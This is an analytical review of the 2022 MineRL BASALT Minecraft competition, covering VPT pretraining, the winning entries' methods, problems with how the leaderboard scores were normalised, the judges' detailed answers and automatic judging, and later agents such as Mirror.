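There are huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs those actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solve this in three steps:

1. Contractors play Minecraft while software records their keys and mouse movements. The researchers use 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out from a video what the player did at each step.
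2. This model labels about 70,000 hours of online video with its best guesses at the actions.
3. The researchers train a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behavioural cloning.

The method works because it is much easier to infer an action afterwards than to predict it. If the inventory is closed in one image and open in the next, the player must have pressed the inventory key. A policy sees only the first of these images, so it has to guess what the player wants to do. In symbols, with o for images, a for actions and T for the last step of a clip:

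inverse dynamics model: p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

policy: π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

The model correctly identified 90.6 per cent of key presses in recordings it had not trained on. Baker and colleagues later found that about 100 hours of recordings, costing around $2,000, would probably have worked almost as well. They estimate that paying contractors to record about as many hours of play as the online videos contained would have cost millions of dollars.

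The largest VPT policy has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. BASALT's rules allowed four days of training on one processor, so no entrant could have trained a comparable model during the contest.

VPT learned some behaviors that reinforcement learning almost never finds by itself. To get a log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries. VPT collected logs, and sometimes crafted them into planks and then a crafting table. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors.

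The pretrained model got much further in the game once it was trained with a reward function. Baker and colleagues first trained it further on videos of the opening minutes of the game, then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This second stage used about 14 billion images, or 22 years of play at normal speed. The agent mined diamonds in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute attempts, compared with 15 per cent for people with the same goal. People made the pickaxe more often, in 12 per cent of attempts compared with the agent's 2.5 per cent. A network that started the reward training from scratch earned almost no reward.

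VPT beat people at mining diamonds when it was trained with a reward, while every agent built on it for BASALT did much worse than people. The missing reward may explain some of the gap, but BASALT's teams also had a tiny fraction of the computing power, and their tasks involve building and herding as well as mining.

Researchers have kept using VPT since the contest. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes STEVE-1, an extension of VPT that can follow written instructions, and *3A-VLA* (2026) includes VPT among the agents it compares.

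### What the baseline could do

For their 2022 baseline, the organisers fine-tuned VPT on each task's human recordings by behavioural cloning. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained network on a smaller, more specific dataset. The setup instructions, which kandi's *basalt-2022-behavioural-cloning-baseline* reproduces, specify the narrowest of the three VPT networks OpenAI released.

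Shu Ishida, who built the voggite entry at Oxford with his supervisor João Henriques, watched the baseline before deciding what to change. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, describes how it behaved on each task:

- It explored fairly well in the cave task and sometimes found a cave by chance. But when it got stuck it tended to dig, which the rules forbade as a way of finding one.
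- It emptied its bucket at random places on the mountain and then carried on exploring.
- In the animal task, it wandered about and occasionally put a fence on the ground or against a wall.
- In the house task, it ran around and dropped building materials here and there.

The 2021 baseline seldom poured the water at all. This one did, but without any apparent plan.

Ishida blames VPT's short memory. VPT takes in the last 128 images, which is 6.4 seconds of play, while people spent an average of 84 seconds on a waterfall. The agent should climb before pouring the water, then go down and turn round afterwards. A mountainside looks much the same up close before and after pouring, and the only clue on the screen may be a small picture of a full or empty bucket. In the building tasks, the agent may similarly lose track of whether it is looking for a site or already working on one.

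This explanation fits what the baseline did, though nobody seems to have tested it by giving VPT a longer memory. Ishida points out that VPT had learned from people exploring, which may also be why it kept exploring.

With VPT, every agent could get around, so the entries now differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, as Milani and colleagues report.

### Detectors and building scripts

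The winning team, GoUp, used VPT mostly for walking. The team seems to have come from NetEase Fuxi AI Lab, the research group of a Chinese games company. It noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around looking for a target and then does something there. The target might be a cave, a mountain top, an animal or a flat piece of ground.

For the walking, the team fine-tuned VPT on the recordings of people looking for caves, which consist mainly of movement. It then trained separate networks to recognise the targets, using images from the official recordings that it had labelled by hand:

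| Target | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Animals | 4,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000 (half of them flat) |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 (250 of them mountain tops) |

This comes to 25,750 images, less than a third of what KAIROS labelled in 2021. The cave and animal networks also locate the target in the image, so the agent can head towards it, whereas KAIROS's classifier only detected whether a scene was present.

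Everything else was hand-written. As in KAIROS's 2021 agent, a state machine switched control between the parts. When a network classified the ground as flat, a script checked this by having the agent perform some actions and comparing the images before and after. The agent could dig or place blocks to level the site. If that failed, it tried elsewhere.

GoUp's agent built a house by running fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS had replayed a whole recording without checking the result, so a small error in direction at the start could spoil everything after it. GoUp's program used the image to work out which stage the building had reached, and corrected the agent's direction with a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in a picture. The method suits Minecraft well because the edges of its blocks all run along the same three axes.

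### Copying the most similar moment

UniTeam, whose members were at universities in Finland, Germany and India, came second with a method that needed no training beyond VPT. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a search through recordings of human players. When the agent sees a hillside, for example, it looks for a moment when a player saw a similar hillside and does what that player did next.

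Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, since a slight turn of the head changes almost every pixel. The team instead ran the recordings through VPT and stored the 1,024 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses an action. These numbers summarise the current image and the ones shortly before it. The distance between the agent's present moment x and a recorded moment y is the L1 distance:

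d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₁₀₂₄ − y₁₀₂₄|

The agent finds the recorded moment with the smallest distance and copies the player's actions step by step, while comparing its own situation with the recording. It searches again when the distance passes a threshold (0.35 in the paper's illustration) or after it has followed the same recording for more than 128 steps. It stands still for the first second of an attempt because VPT needs a few images to produce a useful summary.

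The threshold helps when the agent is stuck. If the player in the recording walks forward while the agent is blocked by a tree, the recorded view keeps changing but the agent's doesn't. The distance grows quickly and triggers a new search. KAIROS's 2021 agent had no reliable way to detect that it was stuck.

Malato and colleagues report that in the cave task, searches triggered by the threshold reduced the average distance from 0.37 to 0.17. This is weak evidence for the method, since a search for the nearest moment will naturally find a nearer one. The reduction doesn't show that copying the player's actions from that moment gets the agent closer to a cave.

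The researchers measured that more directly in two follow-up papers. Since human judges are expensive, they trained a network to recognise the inside of a cave and counted an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. They used 100 of the 5,466 cave recordings and compared their method with all three VPT networks, fine-tuned on the same 100.

| Method | Caves found, 2023 paper | Caves found, 2024 paper |
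|---|---|---|
| Search | 40% | 43% |
| VPT, narrowest network | 15% | 28% |
| VPT, middle network | 25% | 33% |
| VPT, widest network | 30% | 24% |
| GAIL | 0% | 0% |

*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier results, and *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) reports the later ones. Search ranked first both times, but the widest of the three VPT networks went from the best of them to the worst, so chance clearly matters. In the 2024 paper, each method made 60 attempts, three in each of 20 worlds. With that many attempts, search's lead over the middle network is only about 1.1 times its standard error, and its lead over the narrowest, which the contest baseline used, is about 1.7 times.

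Search is also quick to set up. According to the 2024 paper, processing the 100 recordings took 32 minutes, while fine-tuning VPT took 108 to 212 minutes. A larger set of recordings might help the fine-tuned networks more than the search, but the papers report no test of this.

The success rates are probably higher than they would be under the contest's own criterion. The researchers disabled the Escape key, so agents didn't have to recognise that they had found a cave and end the attempt there. In the 2023 paper, they also checked unusual cases by hand, such as an agent that dug its own cave. They chose the cave task because it was the only one of the four for which they had a reliable enough automatic test of success.

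Copying short stretches of play suits a task that is mostly exploring, but it works less well for building, where the next step depends on what the agent has already built. If the agent copies six seconds of one player building a house and then six seconds of another, the walls may not join up. UniTeam had the best score of any team in the cave task but scored close to zero in the others.

### More weight on rare clicks

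The third-placed entry, voggite, kept behavioural cloning and tried to fix its faults. Ishida ran the recordings through VPT once, stored the results and trained only a small new network on them, which let him try out ideas quickly. He could also shuffle the training examples, because VPT no longer had to process each video in order. Milani and colleagues later released training code for researchers that also used VPT's output as the input to a cloned policy, citing the success of this approach in the contest.

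Ishida then weighted each action in the training loss by the inverse of its frequency. In a waterfall recording with one pour and 1,679 steps of walking, the pour counts as much as all the walking combined, so learning to recognise the right moment to pour greatly reduces the loss.

Weighting the loss can also overcorrect. If the network in this example can't recognise the right moment to pour, it minimises the weighted loss by giving pouring a probability of one half at every step instead of 1/1,680, and the agent empties its bucket almost at once. The effect would be less extreme with real recordings, which contain many more than two kinds of action, but the weighting makes an agent more likely to click without necessarily making it better at choosing when.

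Weighting didn't solve the memory problem either. Ishida had first hoped to discover the stages of a task automatically by training a network to group neighbouring images from a recording together. He gave this up, partly because the groups depended only on the current image, and the agent needed information about what it had done earlier.

He settled on a hand-written rule instead. The right mouse button ("use") pours water and places blocks, so an agent's first click usually marks a new stage of the task. In the waterfall task, the agent then turns 180 degrees, walks backwards for five seconds and ends the attempt. This moves it away from the mountain while it faces the water, so the waterfall has a good chance of being in view. In the animal and house tasks, the rule makes the agent less likely to walk and more likely to click again after the first click, so that it stays and builds.

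The rule seems to have worked best for the waterfall, where voggite scored 0.43, second only to GoUp. In the animal task it scored −0.20, almost the same as the baseline. An agent that stands still and places fences has no plan for a pen and no way to fetch the animals, though it may look more purposeful. In the house task voggite scored −0.18, somewhat better than the baseline's −0.42.

### Reward models on top of VPT

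Two teams tried what the organisers had hoped to see, which was to fine-tune VPT with people's judgements of the agent's own behaviour.

KAIROS, whose largely scripted agent had won in 2021, took part again with an algorithm called Preference-Based IQ-Learning. It builds on IQ-Learn, obsidian's 2021 method, in which a Q-function implies a reward for each action. While the agent trains, people compare pairs of videos of its attempts, and their choices train a reward model that shares VPT's network. The Q-function then has two sources to learn from. One part of the loss favours implied rewards that explain the demonstrations, as in IQ-Learn. The other is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which in its standard form is

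(Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)] − r̂)²

where r̂ is the reward model's prediction. The first two terms are the implied reward, so this part pushes it towards what people's comparisons suggest. If the demonstrations show a player walking away from a waterfall, for instance, the comparisons can add that people prefer the attempts in which the waterfall ends up in view.

Reinforcement learning can easily destroy what a network learned in pretraining. Baker and colleagues had seen this in their experiments, where progress stalled unless they penalised the policy for drifting from the original VPT. KAIROS used two similar safeguards: a behavioural-cloning term that kept the policy close to the demonstrations, and a penalty on large changes from one round of training to the next.

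KABasalt, a team from Karlsruhe, planned to train an agent on demonstrations first and then train a reward model on human preferences. Much of the team's work went into making VPT compatible with two public libraries, one for imitation learning and one for reinforcement learning. The libraries required policies and reward models in a form that VPT didn't have.

The two teams scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the baseline's −0.32. These differences are too small to show that the preference training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. KABasalt's score may be due more to the software problems than to the use of reward models. The organisers gave both teams research prizes.

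### The leaderboard and its errors

The two human players whom the judges rated alongside the agents were co-authors of the BEDD paper and expert players, so they set a higher standard than an average player would. Milani and colleagues published these normalised scores:

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
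| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| TheRealMiners | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| corianas | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.24 |
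| Li_and_Ivan | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.72 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Miner007 | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.52 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's win is much more secure than KAIROS's was in 2021, because GoUp stays well ahead if any one of the four tasks is left out. The order of second and third place is less certain. Without the cave task, voggite would pass UniTeam, with a score of 0.02 to UniTeam's −0.01. The teams from fourth place down, including the baseline, are within 0.23 of each other.

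The retrospective's text doesn't always agree with this table. It gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but the team's four scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. The appendix calls the same team GoMiss. The paper also counts 11 teams that scored higher than the baseline, but the table shows eight, one of them by only 0.01. For 2021 it counts ten, but only seven of the ten ranked teams beat the baseline. The counts of 11 and ten match the number of teams in each year's published rankings, so they may be counts of teams that submitted something other than the baseline.

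The paper is also unclear about which players the organisers used to calculate the average and standard deviation for the normalised scores. Normalised scores must add up to zero over the group used to calculate them, but the table's 15 rows add up to between 1.5 and 1.9 on each task, so the group was not just those 15. The BEDD paper explains part of the discrepancy, since the judges saw 17 agents and two of the 13 teams are missing from the table.

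If the organisers used all 17, the two missing teams must have averaged about −0.8, below every listed team and above the random agent, as one would expect of teams left off the bottom of a list. If the organisers used only the 13 teams, the missing two must have averaged about 0.65 and beaten UniTeam to second place, which can't be right. If the organisers left out only the random agent, the missing teams must have been worse than random on three of the four tasks, which seems unlikely. The humans and the random agent were therefore almost certainly in the group.

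A score of zero is thus the average of a group that includes two experts, so a team with a slightly negative score may have been better than most of the other teams. The choice of group probably didn't affect the prizes, because rescaling the scores of the 11 listed teams to have the same spread on each task leaves the top three in the same order.

### The gap between agents and people

The baseline scored about one point more than the random agent, and GoUp scored about one point more than the baseline. GoUp's detectors and scripts therefore added roughly as much as VPT and behavioural cloning had. GoUp still scored 1.44 points less than the lower-rated human.

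The gap varies a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Best entry | Lower human score | Gap | Share of the way from random to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeWaterfall | GoUp, 1.21 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 77% |
| BuildVillageHouse | GoUp, 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.17 | 66% |
| FindCave | UniTeam, 0.56 | 1.94 | 1.38 | 63% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | GoUp, 0.28 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 39% |

The percentages are not success rates, and they may overstate the agents' performance. If judges prefer the human in nearly every comparison, the results show that the human is far better but not by how much, and TrueSkill's starting assumptions limit how far apart the ratings can get.

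Surprisingly, the best agents came closer to human performance on the house task than on the cave task, and did worst on the animal pen. The organisers had meant the cave task to be the easiest. People needed by far the longest for the house, while the pen takes them about two minutes.

A likely reason is that a script can do more of some tasks than of others. Once GoUp's agent had found a flat site, it could build much the same house every time, because the blocks stayed where it put them. Pouring water from a mountain top also took little judgement. Little of the search for a cave can be scripted, so success depends on how well the agent explores. In the animal task, a script can build the fence, but the agent also has to find two animals of the same kind and lead them back to the pen, and they can wander off on the way.

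## What the judges' detailed answers show, and later tests on the same tasks

The TrueSkill ratings show how far GoUp's agent trailed the human players on each task, but not what it did badly. The judges' answers to more specific questions and their written reasons help identify its weaknesses. Milani and colleagues published both for all 3,049 comparisons, along with the videos of the 17 agents.

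Judges answered some questions about whether each player had achieved something specific. For others, they chose which player did better in some respect, or answered "draw" or "not applicable".

| Task | Questions about each player | Questions comparing the two | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1 | 7 | Who was better at noticing caves that came into view? |
| MakeWaterfall | 2 | 4 | Who took the better picture? |
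| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 6 | 4 | Could animals escape from the pen? |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1 | 7 | Whose house better matched the village's style? |

Judges gave between seven and eleven answers per comparison, including the overall choice, for a total of 27,905 answers. The amount of independent evidence is much smaller because all the answers from one comparison come from one person who watched one pair of videos. A judge who likes a player's house, for example, may also judge its location more favorably.

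### What the ratings hide

Milani and colleagues examined the judges' answers to each question for six players: GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two human experts. No learned agent beat the humans on any question.

GoUp's agent came closer than the other agents to the humans' rate of making waterfalls. It did much worse on everything else in that task, including choosing a location and taking a good picture. This fits its design, since it poured the water wherever its network detected a mountain top. A program that checked only for a waterfall would have missed these faults.

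In the cave task, the judges thought GoUp's agent searched sensibly and headed for areas likely to have caves, but it still struggled to find them. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector, which is plausible because separate networks handled walking and cave detection. Running the detector on moments in the videos when a person can see a cave would be an easy way to check. The agent may also have detected caves but failed to get into them.

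The random agent serves as a check on the judges. Milani and colleagues expect it to score badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because an agent that presses random keys does little damage and achieves little else. If the judges had rated its waterfall pictures highly, their answers would be suspect. Its advantage on harm also shows why a designer can't reward an agent only for leaving the village intact. That reward would favour an agent that does nothing, much as Hopper's official reward gave points to a robot that stood still.

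### The tone of the written reasons

Milani and colleagues also used software to classify each written justification as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 per cent of those from comparisons involving a human expert were positive, compared with 74 per cent for GoUp, 66 per cent for UniTeam and 65 per cent for the baseline. The random agent's figure was 63 per cent, which seems high for an agent that presses random keys.

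They suggest that judges may have been positive because they knew the videos came from players in a competition. A simpler explanation is that in each justification, the judge compares two players and explains why one was better. If a judge praises GoUp's waterfall over the random agent's wandering, the text counts as positive for both. The random agent's figure therefore reflects its opponents as much as the agent itself.

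The analysis also doesn't distinguish the baseline from the random agent, although the judges clearly did. Their normalised TrueSkill scores are about one point apart, but the tone of the judges' justifications doesn't differ significantly between the two. To learn more from the text, researchers would need to separate the remarks about each player. A language model could probably do this, because many of the judges wrote about the "left" or "right" player.

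The sample is also a little unclear. Milani and colleagues say the analysis uses 394 comparisons among the six players. But the random agent's percentages fit 213 positive, 28 neutral and 96 negative texts, 337 in all, and the other players' percentages also fit samples too large for 394 comparisons. The figures probably cover every comparison each player took part in.

The tone of the justifications also varied between tasks. About 80 per cent were positive for the cave task, compared with 57 per cent for the animal pen. Milani and colleagues think judges had more successes to write about in the easier tasks and may have found fault with both players in the harder ones.

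### A protocol for later users

With the contest over, researchers who test new agents on the tasks need common rules if their results are to be comparable. Milani and colleagues point to the trouble with obtaining a diamond in MineRL. Many groups claimed to have solved it, often after giving the agent the full game state or simplifying the game. For BASALT they recommend that:

- the agent sees only the screen image;
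- nobody modifies the game environment;
- researchers may simplify the controls, as long as they do so for every method they compare;
- they test on the eleven listed world seeds for each task and rate the agents with TrueSkill;
- people do the final judging.

They also released the software behind the judging website. Researchers only have to add an agent and send judges a link.

Because the seeds are published, anyone can now tune an agent on the worlds that will be used to test it. Milani and colleagues also worry that researchers may overfit to these few tasks and produce a false signal of progress. Unlike the contest, the protocol sets no limit on computing power, so a better result may simply come from a larger network.

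### Automatic judges

Milani and colleagues hoped that BEDD's answers would also help train automatic judges for use during development. They thought the diamond-shovel task might help with this, because researchers can check a reward model against the task's programmed reward.

Nobody seems to have published an automated judge trained on these answers, and there may be too little data to train one. BEDD has only 3,049 overall choices, spread over four tasks, and many of them are draws. The videos also come from just 17 agents, so a network could learn to recognise GoUp's standard house and predict that GoUp wins. Researchers could detect this by testing the network on videos from agents left out of its training data.

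The cave classifier that UniTeam's members built for their follow-up papers is a more limited automatic judge. Malato and colleagues report that it was right about 97.89 per cent of the images in a validation set. At that rate, it would get about 76 of the 3,600 images in a three-minute attempt wrong. The five-second minimum for a success covers 100 images, which protects against scattered errors. It protects less well against repeated ones, such as when the classifier mistakes a dark overhang for a cave the whole time the agent stands under it.

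Other researchers have used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to rate agents. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 3,452 short Minecraft tasks, from hunting a sheep to decorating a cave. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes criteria for each task, then uses images sampled from the agent's video to rate six aspects of its play, including progress on the task and creativity. The researchers report 91.5 per cent alignment with human ratings. GPT-4o did worse when they asked it for scores without criteria. On 30 samples, the automatic ratings cost about an eighth as much as human ones.

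The software can also feed these ratings to an agent as rewards, the use that had made Shah wary of automatic scoring.

Studies outside Minecraft suggest that 91.5 per cent may be too optimistic for BASALT. *BrowserArena* (2025) resembles BASALT in that its judges compare records of two agents using the web and pick one or declare a tie. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with people 68 per cent of the time when given both animated screen recordings and a written log of each agent's actions. Agreement rose to 79 per cent with the log alone and fell to 48 per cent with the recordings alone, though GPT-4o reported more confidence with only the recordings. BASALT's judges have only the video, so the 48 per cent figure is the most relevant. Choosing at random among the three answers would produce agreement about a third of the time.

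Newer models do better, at least on coarse questions. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people and several models rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Two people's ratings were within one level of each other 93.0 per cent of the time, and those of the small model Qwen3.5-9B were within one level of a person's 90.4 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test, since a judge who always chose the middle level would be at most two levels off.

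*VibeVideoBench* (2026) shows that how well model judges agree with people depends on what they have to decide. Panels of models judged videos that other models had produced by writing code. The panels ranked nine systems much as people did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.98, but agreed with people on only 70 to 73 per cent of individual pairs. When people called both videos in a pair bad, the panels gave them the same scores as other videos. This is a serious weakness for BASALT, where two agents often both fail, because a model judge might rank many agents correctly and still fail to detect that none of them had built a pen.

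Code is more reliable than video for checking facts. *SWE-Game* (2026) tests computer games written by AI. Its automatic checks of how the games ran had a balanced accuracy of 93 per cent (the average of the accuracy on correct features and on faulty ones), compared with 78 per cent for a model that watched video. But the model's scores for visual quality correlated well with people's, at 0.83. In BASALT, a program could count the animals in the pen from the game's internal data, while a person or model judges the style of the house.

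### Mirror, an agent that plans in video

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of a new agent, Mirror, on all four tasks. The aim was to learn from videos of people without any record of which keys they pressed.

Mirror consists of two networks. The video planner looks at recent images from the game and generates a short video of what a person doing the task would see next. The action model then chooses the keys and mouse movements to make this happen. If o stands for real images, ô for planned ones and a for actions, each step works like this:

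ô_{t+1} ~ p_planner(· | o_1, …, o_t, task)

a_t ~ p_action(· | o_1, …, o_t, ô_{t+1})

The action model does the same job as VPT's inverse dynamics model, but it learns from the agent's own play instead of from contractors' recordings, by maximising

log p_action(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, o_{t+1})

The last image in this formula is the one that actually followed the action, so even a failed attempt provides correct training data. Suppose the plan shows water pouring from the bucket, but the action model presses the wrong mouse button and the agent swings its arm. The network still learns what that button does. The planner then makes a new plan from the current image, again showing the water pouring. Because the researchers add random noise to the actions, the agent eventually presses the right button, and the network learns what that one does too. An agent exploring at random would have to reach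 the ledge with the bucket in its hand before it could learn this.

The planner is based on Cosmos3-Nano, a 14-billion-parameter video model from Nvidia. Ryu and colleagues trained it on about 2,900 hours of the Minecraft recordings made for VPT, then on BASALT's demonstrations for each task. A video doesn't show when a player presses Escape, so they trained the planner to generate a grey screen when a person would press it. The action model needed only five hours of play, or 360,000 steps.

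Those five hours don't include the planner's Minecraft pretraining, which took about 4,700 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 processors. The contest allowed 96 hours on a single, much older K80. Mirror's results therefore show what is possible on the tasks in 2026, but they are weak evidence of which method would have won under the contest's rules.

Ryu and colleagues used the eleven world seeds from the contest. For the 2022 entries, they took the videos from BEDD. They also tested four more recent Minecraft agents that follow written instructions: STEVE-1, GROOT, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA. These are the success rates:

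| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Mirror, action model trained on human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA, each | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
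| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract claims that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks, but the table supports this only for caves. Mirror ties with GoUp on waterfalls and never completes either building task. Every agent's percentages match a whole number of successes out of 11 attempts per task, so GoUp succeeded in 20 of its 44 attempts and Mirror in 13. The body of the paper more carefully claims that Mirror beats every method without hand-written parts.

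Even that claim rests on few attempts. Mirror found nine caves and UniTeam seven, but two equally good agents would differ by two or more in over half of such tests. The waterfall result is stronger. If two equally good agents had four successes between them in 11 attempts each, one agent would have all four only about 9 per cent of the time, and eight of the agents in this test had none. The eighth, VIPER, which rewards an agent for matching a video model's predictions, failed every task. Mirror is probably the first agent to make and photograph waterfalls using only learned behaviour.

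Ishida had blamed the 2022 baseline's failures on VPT's 6.4-second memory. Mirror's planner has direct access to only the last eight seconds, but the stored summary of each image can also carry information from the 12 seconds before it. This may help the agent remember its waterfall, though Mirror differs from VPT in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether it does.

The agent probably fails the building tasks because of its plans. Giving the action model human training data added one success each for caves and waterfalls and none for pens or houses. An experiment on the separate diamond task also suggests that planning is the problem. Ryu and colleagues replaced the planner with one that ran an expert agent in a copy of the game and showed Mirror the result. Mirror then learned to mine diamonds, which it had never done when it used its own planner and learned from its own play.

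### Pass or fail instead of comparison

Ryu and colleagues replaced the judges' comparisons with fixed criteria. An agent passes the cave task if it enters a cave or ravine, and the waterfall task if it pours the water and the final image shows the waterfall. For Mirror, a grey screen from the planner or the end of the time limit counts as pressing Escape. The paper gives no criteria for the pen or the house, so it is unclear exactly what GoUp's 91 per cent for houses means.

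A success rate is much easier to understand than a normalised TrueSkill score, and it doesn't change when other agents join the test. The new figures come from the 2022 videos, so they also help to interpret the old scores. UniTeam's 0.56 in the cave task, for example, corresponds to seven caves in 11 attempts. For the waterfall, the pass rate agrees with the judges' more detailed answers. Ryu and colleagues found that GoUp's script could pour the water and then leave the agent frozen underwater, which would explain both its low pass rate and its poor pictures.

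On the house task, GoUp's pass rate is close to the human players' 100 per cent, but the judges gave it 1.11 against 2.28 for the lower-rated human. They evidently saw large differences between houses that all passed, and the criteria leave these differences out. Ryu and colleagues stress the words "beautiful", "aesthetic" and "nice" when they introduce the waterfall task, but their criterion measures none of these qualities, so a close-up of nothing but water would pass.

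Pass-or-fail scores also hide differences between failures. Every agent except GoUp scored zero on the animal pen, whether it built half a fence or wandered out of the village. Researchers trying to improve an agent need to know which of these it did, and they can find out by comparing two videos.

Mirror's training didn't use the criteria, so there is no particular reason to expect Mirror to exploit them. Its waterfalls may be quite good. Ryu and colleagues could test this by adding its videos to BEDD's website and asking people to compare them with the 2022 entries from the same seeds. At 2022 prices, this would cost about $870.

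Most newer Minecraft benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing tasks that a program can check. *MineCEraft* (2026) tests whether a building has usable stairs with a program that searches for a walkable route from the ground to the upper level. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write both the tasks and the rules for scoring them, such as whether the player holds a certain item. Human reviewers still had to check the tasks and rules, and they rejected 226 of the 1,039 tasks for reasons such as a poor scene or rules that didn't match the goal.

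General-purpose models have become good at navigating Minecraft. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could visit a series of places in Minecraft copies of real locations, and checked their positions automatically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6 per cent of the tasks. It could consult a map and write short programs to control the player, neither of which BASALT's agents could do. Nobody appears to have published results for such models on BASALT's four tasks. MineRL waits for each action, so even a slow model could attempt them, though a single attempt could require thousands of decisions.

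## Why entries with hand-written parts won and live feedback was little used

Shah and colleagues expected in their 2021 proposal that entrants would have to use and improve methods of learning from human feedback to do well. The winners of both years did use such methods, as the organisers broadly defined them, by training networks on recordings of people and on labelled images. But they wrote much of the rest of their agents by hand. None of the top teams in 2021 used live feedback, in which people respond to the agent while it trains, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. In 2022, KAIROS and KABasalt set out to train VPT on people's judgements of the agent's own behaviour, and both scored slightly below the behavioural-cloning baseline.

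The proposal named efficient use of human feedback as an aim of the contest, alongside solving the tasks, but the judges compared only how well the agents did the tasks. An agent that learned from one hour of feedback scored no higher than an equally good one that needed ten hours, or one whose designers had spent weeks labelling images.

### Four tasks known in advance

The organisers scored entries on all four tasks, hoping that writing four scripts would be too much work. But the tasks overlap, which reduced that work. Goecks and colleagues chose scenes for their classifier that several tasks could share. Their label for open, flat ground, for example, helped the agent find sites for both the pen and the house. In 2022 GoUp used a single walking network for all four tasks.

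Scripts also work well for the rare actions that agents learn badly by imitation. A programmer can write the click that empties the bucket with one line of code. Scripts are easier to repair, too. If a scripted agent turns the wrong way after pouring the water, its developer can see this in one video and change the turn. A video of a trained network that never pours doesn't show whether the cause is the data, the size of the network or the length of training, so the developer has to train again to check each possibility.

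Goecks and colleagues recommend mixing scripts with learning when experts understand the parts of a task and human data is scarce. Both conditions held in 2021. In 2022 entrants had thousands of recordings, but the winning team still relied on scripts. The ease of breaking these tasks into steps therefore probably mattered more than the shortage of data.

Only the 2022 result clearly favours scripts, though. KAIROS's lead in 2021 over obsidian, which wrote no building scripts, was well within chance.

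### The cost of live feedback

AIcrowd's 2022 rules required a team that wanted live feedback to provide an interface and a guide of at most ten pages explaining the job. The training program could collect feedback in batches, such as ten minutes every hour, which is workable for a finished method. Ten hours of feedback would have covered sixty such batches.

Live feedback was most expensive while a team was developing its method, because the organisers supplied contractors only when they retrained the finalists' agents. During the contest, teams had to find their own people. Each new version of a method could need up to ten more hours of these people's time, so ten versions could need up to 100 hours. The organisers' $500 grants were meant for computing.

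Labels took less effort to provide than live feedback, and the ten-hour limit on live feedback didn't cover labels that a team prepared beforehand. At one second each, KAIROS's 81,888 labels from 2021 would have taken almost 23 hours, more than twice that limit. Labels also stay correct when the agent changes, whereas comparisons between an agent's attempts go out of date as it learns new behaviour. This is why Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training in their Atari experiments.

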